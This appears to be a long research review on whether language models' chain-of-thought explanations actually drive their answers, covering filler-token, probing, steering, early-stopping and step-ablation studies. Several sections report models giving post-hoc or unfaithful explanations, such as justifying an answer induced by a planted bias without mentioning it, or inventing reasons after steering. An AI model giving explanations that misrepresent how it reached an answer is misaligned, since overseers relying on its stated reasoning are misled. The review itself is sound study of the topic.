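If a model uses the facts in its thinking, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every fact with a web search. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still tended to do worse, but by much less than the overall figures suggest. The researchers measured this difference by fitting a line through the results for individual questions. Some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind, so chance variation alone can tilt the line in the direction they found.

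They also didn't insert false facts and measure the effect. A model that is unsure about a topic on one attempt may write a false fact and then give a wrong answer, without the false fact causing the error. So the result is consistent with false facts doing harm, but doesn't establish that they do.

Checking the facts a model states while thinking could make its answers more accurate. Ordinary thinking gave the right answer 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The researchers estimate that keeping only attempts that stated facts and got them all right would raise these figures to 31.3% and 59.8%. That would require a way to check the facts, and a user who could look them all up might look up the answer instead.

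### The same reasoning in more words

For mathematics, the evidence favours content much more strongly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models solve the same problems many times. They then paired each short solution with one at least 50% longer that another language model judged to follow the same plan. Both solutions came from the model being tested, so neither was unusual input for it.

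On competition problems, the longer solutions of 13 reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than their shorter ones. For five models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. For ordinary models, they were 0.4 points more accurate with one judge and 2.4 points less accurate with another, so it's unclear whether length helped or hurt. On school arithmetic, some ordinary models were more accurate in their longer solutions, Mistral-7B by 7.9 points.

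A model tends to write more when it has trouble with a problem, so longer solutions look much worse than shorter ones unless the solutions being compared follow the same plan. This matters for interpreting the clinical experiments by Wu and colleagues, where models lost more accuracy when their explanations were longer. In Wang and Reid's data, a similar pattern almost disappeared once the two solutions followed the same plan.

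They also had a model label what the extra text did, without telling it which solution was right. Checking a result affected which solution won, most clearly in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but restating or elaborating on a step did not.

But even the short solutions were complete chains of thought, and they may already have given the models all the computation they needed. The comparison shows that lengthening an existing chain of thought adds little, but not how much the length of the short one contributed.

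Another experiment by Wang and Reid comes closer to separating the effect of the words from that of the extra computation. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, cut off the last step, and had a model rewrite them at several lengths. Six models then read a rewritten solution and gave the answer. A version of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answering. Padding that version to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A version of about 139 words, all of it reasoning, scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded one.

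Filler clearly did far less than reasoning, but Wang and Reid go slightly too far in saying that it recovered none of the benefit, since the 4.9 points for Mistral-7B were statistically significant. The solutions were correct and nearly finished, so they show the value of content at its best, and a model's own explanation is often worse.

#### What the words add to the numbers

These experiments also give evidence on whether only the intermediate results matter. In one problem, a man has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. A short solution says 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and 9 × 2. A wordy one also describes each event. In their main tests, Wang and Reid hid the numbers in both versions before the model answered, and accuracy was typically 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy version.

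When Wang and Reid hid the numbers more thoroughly, the advantage of the wordy version roughly tripled. Without numbers, the short version contains almost no information, while the wordy one still shows that the man buys toys, gives some away and doubles the rest. So words can convey part of the method. But a model that writes its own chain of thought can use the numbers in it, and Wang and Reid treat the larger figure as the result of a stress test, not as an estimate of how much words normally help.

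### Do wrong steps work too?

If only the extra computation mattered, a wrong step should help as much as a right one. Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one in the solutions they gave the models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, accuracy was 9 to 34 points lower than when the models answered directly, without any reasoning text, and close to what guessing would give.

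Such tests can mislead if the text also states the answer. A solution to a GSM8K problem often ends with "The answer is" and a number, so a model may copy the number and ignore the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a check for this that leaves every step correct and changes only the number at the end. Wang and Reid cut the last step from their GSM8K solutions, so the models had no final answer to copy.

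Wang and Reid cite 2024 experiments by Jin and colleagues in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning could still be effective if they were long enough. This doesn't establish that the gain comes from extra computation rather than from the words, because the mistakes were in examples about other problems. The model still wrote its own steps for the new problem, and those steps may have been correct. A flawed example can still show a model that it should write several steps before answering.

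The same distinction applies to training. Wadhwa and colleagues trained student models on scrambled explanations. The scrambling did little harm when the explanation came after the answer, but a lot when the student had to write it first. A model can learn something useful from bad text even if it can't rely on such text when it answers.

Gekhman and colleagues cite *Beyond Semantics*, by Stechly and colleagues (2025), among papers reporting that reasoning models may omit steps needed to derive the answer. If such a model reaches the correct answer through valid reasoning, it must have worked through the missing steps without writing them down. The text would then be incomplete, but the written steps could still have been necessary.

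### How the gain divides, by task

In two of these papers, the researchers measured direct answering, meaningless text and real reasoning on the same task. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of the total effect that meaningless text achieved by itself.

| Task | Direct | Meaningless text | Real reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gekhman and colleagues) | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 77% |
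| Facts from templates, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gekhman and colleagues) | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 87% |
| Matching pairs of disguised numbers, small trained transformer (Pfau and colleagues) | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |

When a model gets one attempt at a factual question, relevant words add less than two points, and meaningless text of the right length gives most of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts account for most of the benefit, but they rely mainly on results from many attempts at each question, which give more weight to answers that the model rarely finds.

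The two shares for facts are rough, because the accuracy with real reasoning comes from a separate calculation in the same paper, and part of the gain from meaningless text may be due to the thinking mode. A short list of facts could also recover some of the same answers as extra computation, so a share of 77% for one doesn't leave exactly 23% for the other.

The third row shows how much filler can help on a task that suits it, after a model has been trained specifically to use it. It is weak evidence about models that have had only ordinary training.

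In school mathematics, nearly all of the gain comes from the content of the explanation. Dots did not help Wei and colleagues' models, and padding helped Wang and Reid's only slightly. Recent models can gain ten points or more from filler on multiplication and short calculations, but Baherwani and colleagues describe this as small compared with the gain from a written chain of thought on the same problems. Longer calculations should depend even more on content.

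The recent filler experiments don't cover tasks of judgement, such as labelling a film review or reading a patient's record. On these tasks, explaining first often has almost no effect on accuracy or lowers it, so there may be no gain to attribute to either the words or the extra computation. The words could still matter if filler lowered accuracy and a good explanation restored it.

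## Has the model settled its answer before it explains?

If a model has already settled on an answer when it starts to explain, the explanation can't improve its accuracy much. That could be why explaining first so often doesn't help on tasks like the film review. Lanham and colleagues call such text post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the model generates it after the conclusion is already established. A model can write three paragraphs before the word "positive" even if it was certain to write "positive" from the start.

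### Reasons for contradictory answers

The first evidence came from models' behaviour. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models wrote plausible justifications for that answer without mentioning the bias. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary prompts, which don't contain planted biases.

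Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same thing in plain questions. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it left out the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

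The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across all questions of that type.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

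GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had the highest rate, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. With a much larger budget, Claude's rate rose slightly because it made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

The low rates don't show that reasoning models work out their answers while they explain. This test detects only contradictions between a model's answers. If a model has learned where both places are, it gets both versions right and passes, whether it settled its answers before or during the explanations.

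The high rates could also arise because swapping the places changes which facts the model recalls, and those facts then produce the answer. In that case, the explanation would help determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not established the direction of causation. They favour the post-hoc reading, partly because the changes are so systematic. For instance, a model may give a film two different release dates, which lets it keep the same answer.

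### Two ways to find an unwritten answer

To get past this, researchers look inside the network for an answer that the model hasn't written yet. One method is to train a probe:

1. The researchers have the model answer many questions with a full chain of thought. They save its activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes at each token.
2. They label these activations with the answer that the model eventually gave, whether or not it was right.
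3. They fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
4. They apply the classifier to new questions at different points in the text, and count how often it picks the eventual answer.

The other method, forced answering, needs no training. The researchers cut the chain of thought short, as Lanham and colleagues did, then insert the marker that ends the thinking and read the model's probability for each option. The result shows what the model can do at that point with the information a probe would find in the network.

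Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also had a second language model read the text so far and identify which option, if any, the first model had settled on. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the network contains information that the text doesn't yet show.

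A probe given a single token's activations reached only 32% accuracy on four-option questions. One that could combine all the tokens so far reached 88%, averaged over the whole text. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the 88% probe wasn't simply solving the questions itself.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up much later. On the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond, all three started with low accuracy. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader improved over the text, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B showed a much weaker contrast between the two benchmarks, with a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA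 Diamond.

One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses are the most likely to be purely post-hoc, and they contained fewer than half as many reversals and second thoughts per step as the others.

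### Pushing the decision from inside

A probe can only show that an answer is predictable. To find out whether the information it reads has any influence, researchers change that information and see what happens. This is called steering. Let μ_yes be the average activation just before the explanation in cases where the model ends up answering yes, and μ_no the same for no. Then

w = μ_yes − μ_no

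x′ = x + α · w

where x is the activation in a new case, x′ replaces it, and α sets the strength and direction of the push.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five small models from 2024 on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They measured their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

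| Task | AUC before the explanation | Gain from explaining first |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues point out that the probes are weakest on logical deduction, where explaining helps most. That fits the idea that the model works out those answers in the written explanation. But explaining helped almost as much on the sports questions, where a probe could predict most of the answers in advance. Gemma 2 9B gained 11.2 points on them, and the probe's AUC was 0.956. A gain of that size needs only about one answer in nine to change, so a probe can be right nearly all the time and still miss the cases where the explanation matters.

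Steering along w flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it called the sentence plausible and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. The model appears to have made up a reason to fit the answer that steering produced.

Cox and colleagues had a language model sort the steered explanations by type of error. In a random sample of 200, 47 reasoned correctly from a false premise, 40 drew the wrong conclusion from true premises, and 108 had both a false premise and faulty reasoning. Those 108 could just mean that the steering had damaged the model's reasoning.

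Another problem is that they added w at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, so steering may have acted on the answer directly. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, steering had a negligible effect, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. At least in that model, this method couldn't change an answer that a probe could read early.

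Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. These models had to decide whether to call a tool, an outside program that the model can run. Before the models wrote a word, probes could predict their decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of test questions. The strongest push flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push.

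In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues see this as evidence that the models encode the decision first and rationalise it afterwards. One of their own results complicates that. With thinking on, the strongest push flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, but with thinking off it flipped only 18% to 29%. If the text merely justified a finished decision, it's odd that writing it made the decision easier to change. The text may have carried part of the effect. (Or the push simply had more tokens to act on.)

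### The point where the answer settles

An answer doesn't have to settle before the explanation or at the end of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of the chain of thought in three open reasoning models. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer after sentence i. The settling point is the sentence with the largest jump:

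Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

With gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one sentence rather than gradually. Gemma 4 26B tended to settle after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, both models often produced rechecks and expressions of doubt that no longer affected the answer.

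Before the settling point, the model was often fairly confident of a different answer, which it then revised. Those chains of thought were more than twice as long as the ones in which it went straight to its final answer. Corrupting the numbers in the text before the settling point also harmed the answer far more than corrupting them after it.

Scalena and colleagues left out every case where the model was right without any reasoning, so these results can't show how often the whole explanation has no effect on the answer. That exclusion may also explain why they find that the point where the model settles on its answer depends mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues find that it depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. The exclusion would remove the kind of easy recall questions that Boppana and colleagues rely on.

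### A leaning, a feature of the question or a decision?

Even a confident early probe reading can be wrong about what comes next. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of Python code. As DeepSeek-R1 considered the options, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Early readings from the tool-calling probes matched the readings at the end of the thinking over 80% of the time, but up to a fifth may have differed.

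A probe may also detect a property of the question rather than the model's choice. One of the anachronism questions has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A network that has read this sentence will probably represent that something in it is impossible, and a probe can predict the answer from that alone. Cox and colleagues accept this, and think their probes find general concepts like "impossible" rather than a stored answer. They argue that it is still reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer if its presence is enough to determine what the model will say. That seems fair for anachronisms, where recognizing that something is impossible nearly settles the answer. It's less convincing for tool calls. If a prompt lists no tools, the decision is easy to predict from the prompt, even if the model hasn't made it yet.

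A natural check is to compare the probe with a second classifier trained on the words of the prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026) did this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, which read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, while the others came from specially written scenarios, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. To prevent this, they tested the probe within one type of scenario at a time.

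| What the classifier reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the chain of thought, the probe predicted the model's decision no better than the words of the prompt alone would allow. Probes can detect such decisions when they exist. When Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide immediately, a probe detected the decision at the prompt position with an AUC of 0.997.

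A probe could tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for (such as correcting a fact or defining a concept) about half the time before the reasoning began, but only a third of the time by the end. The model seems to have identified the kind of situation at once and settled on a response later. A researcher using a less careful probe could easily mistake that early identification for an early decision.

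This result comes from one small model on one task with synthetic conversations, and the readings along the chain of thought come from only 196 examples. On full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the probe did find a modest early signal beyond the words of the prompt. The jump at the end is hard to interpret because the model may have written down its decision by then, and the probe may just be detecting that text. The flat stretch before the jump is stronger evidence, and it is enough to refute the general claim that models decide first and explain afterwards. It doesn't undermine the MMLU results, where forced answers confirm what the probes found.

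### Stopping early and counting right answers

The later text is useful to the extent that it helps the model get more questions right. Most of the probe results above measure agreement with the model's own final answer instead. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, and 90 of its final answers match the ones it would have given at the start. Of the other ten, eight change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. A probe that reads the early answers would predict the final answers with 90% accuracy, even though the explanation raised the model's accuracy by six percentage points.

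Let z_t be the part of the explanation written by the time someone stops the model. Then, with A for accuracy as before,

total effect = [A(z_t) − A(0)] + [A(z) − A(z_t)]

The first bracket is what the text before the stop added, and the second is what the rest would have added. If only the second is close to zero, the model wrote too much. The explanation as a whole added nothing only if the two cancel out or are both close to zero.

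Two of the research teams used probes to stop models once the answer seemed settled, then measured accuracy. Boppana and colleagues report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. The table uses their detailed figures for DeepSeek-R1, which differ from these. The last column gives accuracy after stopping as a share of accuracy with the full text.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept | Source |
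|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | 97% | Boppana and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 50% | 97% | Boppana and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, competition mathematics, early stop | 39% | 89% | Scalena and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, competition mathematics, later stop | 26% | 98% | Scalena and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, logic puzzles | 6% | 89% | Scalena and colleagues |

The DeepSeek-R1 results on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU support the view that much of the model's text is unnecessary. But a model that kept 97% of a 90% score would still lose 2.7 points, which a user might notice.

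On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Either the last stretch of text mattered, or the probe, which was trained on mathematics problems, sometimes triggered the stop too soon. The losses would probably be smaller on a full set of questions, because Scalena and colleagues excluded those that the model could answer without reasoning.

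Forcing an answer can also make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suspect that smaller models do badly partly because the abrupt end of the thinking is unfamiliar to them. Some of the accuracy lost by stopping early may therefore be due to the interruption itself rather than the missing text.

Cutting 68% of the explanation still leaves about a third of it, and DeepSeek-R1 may have needed that third, even on MMLU. An experimenter would have to compare the model's answers with those it gives directly, without explaining first, to show that the whole explanation was unnecessary.

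## Does the answer change when the explanation is changed?

Stopping a model early can only show whether the end of its explanation matters. Experimenters can also delete a sentence from the middle, insert a mistake or reword a passage. They keep the question x fixed, replace the explanation z with an altered version z′, have the model answer again, and count:

change rate = share of questions on which y(x, z′) differs from y(x, z)

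Here y(x, z) is the answer the model gives after x and z. The change rate measures dependence, not accuracy.

Researchers run this test in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Some have the model answer straight after the edit, while others let it rewrite the rest of its explanation first, so it can build on the edit or correct it. Some count any change in the answer, while others count only a switch to the answer the edit implies. In all the experiments below, the question stays in the prompt, so a model that can answer without an explanation can ignore the edit.

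### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant that is now long out of date. In each test, they cut its explanations short, added mistakes to them, paraphrased them, or replaced them with dots. The explanations averaged only four sentences, far fewer than a reasoning model writes.

To insert a mistake, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, as in the TV sum. The assistant then wrote everything after that sentence again. The table shows the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the explanation or inserted a mistake.

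| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 82% → 84% |
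| ARC, hard half (school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% → 90% |
| ARC, easy half (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On every task, adding mistakes to the explanation changed more answers than cutting it did. Part of that difference may come from the new continuation the assistant wrote after a mistake was added, which can change the answer by itself.

Answers depended on the explanation about as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, but explaining first lowered the model's accuracy by almost five points on HellaSwag and raised it by almost four on MMLU. Gains and losses partly cancel in the accuracy figures, so answers can depend heavily on explanations that make them less accurate overall.

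For the paraphrase test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of each explanation, and the assistant continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks, so the assistant probably wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. Replacing the explanation with dots didn't improve accuracy, although filler does help some recent models.

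Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often an answer given after an explanation differed from the answer given without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often as the models got larger and more often as the problems got harder.

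The researchers concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. But the result may only mean that larger models relied less on the written explanation because they could solve more of each problem in one pass. That doesn't make the explanation unfaithful.

### When any one step is enough

Later researchers applied the same idea to single steps. For an explanation with steps s₁ to sₙ, two common measures are:

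step necessity = share of steps whose removal changes the answer

step sufficiency = share of steps that recover the answer when the model sees only that step

(Definitions vary. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies sufficiency to the whole chain, and asks whether it produces the right answer where an empty or incorrect chain would not.)

It is tempting to read low necessity as a sign that an explanation is useless. An invented example shows why that is a mistake. A model has to say whether 391 is a prime number. When it answers directly, it wrongly says yes. When it explains first, it writes:

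1. 17 × 23 = 391.
2. 391 = 20² − 3² = (20 − 3) × (20 + 3).
3. 391 ÷ 23 = 17.

Each of the three lines is enough to show that 391 is not prime. If an experimenter deletes any one of them, the model still answers correctly from the other two, so step necessity is zero. If the experimenter deletes all three, the model goes back to its wrong answer, so the correct answer depended on the explanation even though no single step was necessary.

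Necessity can also be low when the steps form a strict sequence, because deleting a step from a finished explanation leaves the later steps that it helped produce. In the TV sum, deleting the multiplication leaves "7.2%" and the choice of option D in the text. The model can copy either, even though it may have needed the multiplication to write them.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, similarly distinguish whether the model wrote a step in vain from whether it still needs the step to reach the answer. Their experiment addresses the second question. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models, cut them after each step, and looked for the earliest point at which the model could give the right answer. Depending on the model and the problems, 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point. On the hardest competition problems,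 the range was 46% to 85%.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because an early right answer counted even if the model answered wrongly at the next cut. The researchers also made their first cut after the first step. In many cases that step was enough, but the model might have answered correctly without it.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, reading the same shortened solutions. For one of the four models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the share of unneeded steps fell from about 91% to between 31% and 34%. The openings of Qwen3's solutions evidently didn't contain enough for GPT-4o-mini to finish the problem. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style of text. It may also just be better at solving the problem from the question alone.

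### Sixteen models, one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured step necessity and sufficiency in 16 models on up to six tasks. They had each model reason in steps, then queried it again with one sentence removed (to test necessity) or with only one sentence kept (to test sufficiency). The table gives some of their results as percentages, with necessity first.

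| Model | Film reviews | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 8.8 / 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 / 91.4 | 4.8 / 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 / 79.5 | 1.4 / 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 / 60.7 | 28.4 / 70.5 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 / 96.8 | 15.7 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 / 44.3 | 91.3 / 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 / 1.6 | 87.5 / 1.7 |

One film review reads "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about it, and any one of them was enough for the label "negative". The review was still in the prompt, so the model may have been able to predict the label without any of the sentences.

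The first version of the paper called most of the reasoning it tested decorative. The latest version distinguishes three modes by also comparing accuracy with and without an explanation:

| Mode | Gain from explaining first | Step necessity | Combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | 7 |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | 6 |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | 9 |

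This is an improvement, because the explanation in the example about 391 would no longer count as mere decoration. Basu and Chakraborty found no combination with high necessity and a small gain. They take this as support for their scheme, reasoning that an explanation must help if its steps matter. The results on LogiQA and HellaSwag suggest otherwise, because answers there depended on the explanation even though explaining first brought little or no gain.

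#### Answers that the scoring program may have missed

The main example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on arithmetic, where explaining first supposedly raised accuracy by 94 points even though necessity was about 1%. That gain depends on Kimi's accuracy when it answers directly, and the measurements of direct answering look wrong. Without an explanation, Kimi labelled only 3% of film reviews correctly, while guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

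Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi can't function without written steps. To rule out a problem with the format, they tried three versions of the direct prompt, and Kimi scored 0% with all of them. But random guessing would be right about half the time. To score zero, Kimi would have to pick the wrong label every time or produce output in which the scoring program found no label, and the second is far more likely. If the output was empty or cut off, rewording the prompt wouldn't necessarily fix it.

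The results for o4-mini are suspect too. Given a review and one sentence of its own explanation, it gave its original label only 1.6% of the time. If its replies were all readable, it chose the opposite label the other 98.4% of the time. In arithmetic, deleting one sentence of its solution changed its answer 87.5% of the time, although it still had the whole problem and the rest of the solution. As a reasoning model, it could also have solved the problem again. Unreadable replies could explain both results, because they would probably count as failures in the sufficiency test and as changed answers in the necessity test.

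Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault. Their program misread Claude's answers in a task that involved sorting news stories by topic, which gave an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After they corrected it, accuracy was 86% and necessity was 3.5%. Nemotron-Ultra's results on medical questions, 26% accuracy and 73% necessity, are almost identical to Claude's before the correction. The cause may be different, but the similarity is a good reason to check for the same fault.

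The paper's main claim is that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model's answer depend on its reasoning steps. The evidence comes from o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models. But the DeepSeek models are smaller models trained on R1's outputs, so they are poor evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

The low figures are more credible than the high ones, because unreadable answers would tend to raise necessity. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-5.4 almost never needs any particular sentence to label a film review. For three other models, each tested on 100 reviews, explaining first changed accuracy by between −5 and +6 points. This supports the doubt about explanations, at least for film reviews.

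#### Could there be a thousand routes?

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundant steps could make useful reasoning look decorative, and they try to rule this out. They argue that if an explanation contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, step necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's step necessity is 0.1%, so they infer that its explanation would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a short film review.

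The inference gets the direction of the bound wrong. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so GPT-5.4 could have at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since the model can use one when the other is missing, and the example about 391 has three.

Another of their experiments suggests that redundancy does matter. They wrote artificial reviews in which either one word decided the label or the signals conflicted, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Claude's step necessity was 3% on the first kind and 35% on the second, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. A plausible reason is that every sentence about a one-sided review supports the same label. When the signals conflict, removing one sentence can change which label has more support.

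### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues use a finer measure, the True Thinking Score, which averages the two shifts in confidence by which they identified decorative steps. Let y* be the model's final answer, s a step, s′ the step with altered numbers, C the steps before it, and C′ those steps with altered numbers. The score of s is

N = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

S = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

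score = ½ · (|N| + |S|)

N measures necessity and S measures sufficiency. In the 391 example, the third line might have a low N but a high S, so the score could reflect a contribution that simply deleting the line would not show.

The researchers ignore the signs of N and S, so a step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that supports it. The score therefore measures how strongly a step influences the answer but not whether that influence is good.

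A step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it shifts the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. High scores were rare in the one smaller model for which the researchers give details. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 on a harder set of problems.

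Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one, a model simplified an expression to cot x and then confirmed the result. Altering the numbers in the check had almost no effect on the model's confidence. This is unsurprising, because a check that finds no error doesn't change the answer. But Zhao and colleagues also put errors into the earlier steps, and in some cases the model still gave the wrong answer even though the check was correct.

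The score can underrate early steps because the researchers measure the model's confidence right after each step. In the digit table from earlier, the model has to do eight lookups but can do only four in one pass. If the researchers stopped it after its first written digit, 0, it would have to guess the final digit, whether the text contained the correct 0 or a wrong digit. The first step would therefore score zero, although every later step builds on it. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, as this weakness would lead us to expect.

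The score was tested by removing steps from finished explanations. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps had little effect on accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This shows that the score can identify steps the model no longer needs to read once the explanation is finished, though the model may still have needed them to write the remaining steps.

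A training experiment comes closer to showing that a model can do without part of its explanation, because the model learned to leave that part out. Researchers trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened explanations. It then wrote 488 tokens per competition problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third.) On school arithmetic, the text got a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

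### Edits that imply a particular answer

A changed answer is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows in advance what it should change to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built a task that makes this possible. The prompt contains facts about invented names, and the model has to follow two to six facts in a row, writing the name it reaches at each step. If the researchers replace one of the names it wrote, the facts in the prompt determine what the new answer should be.

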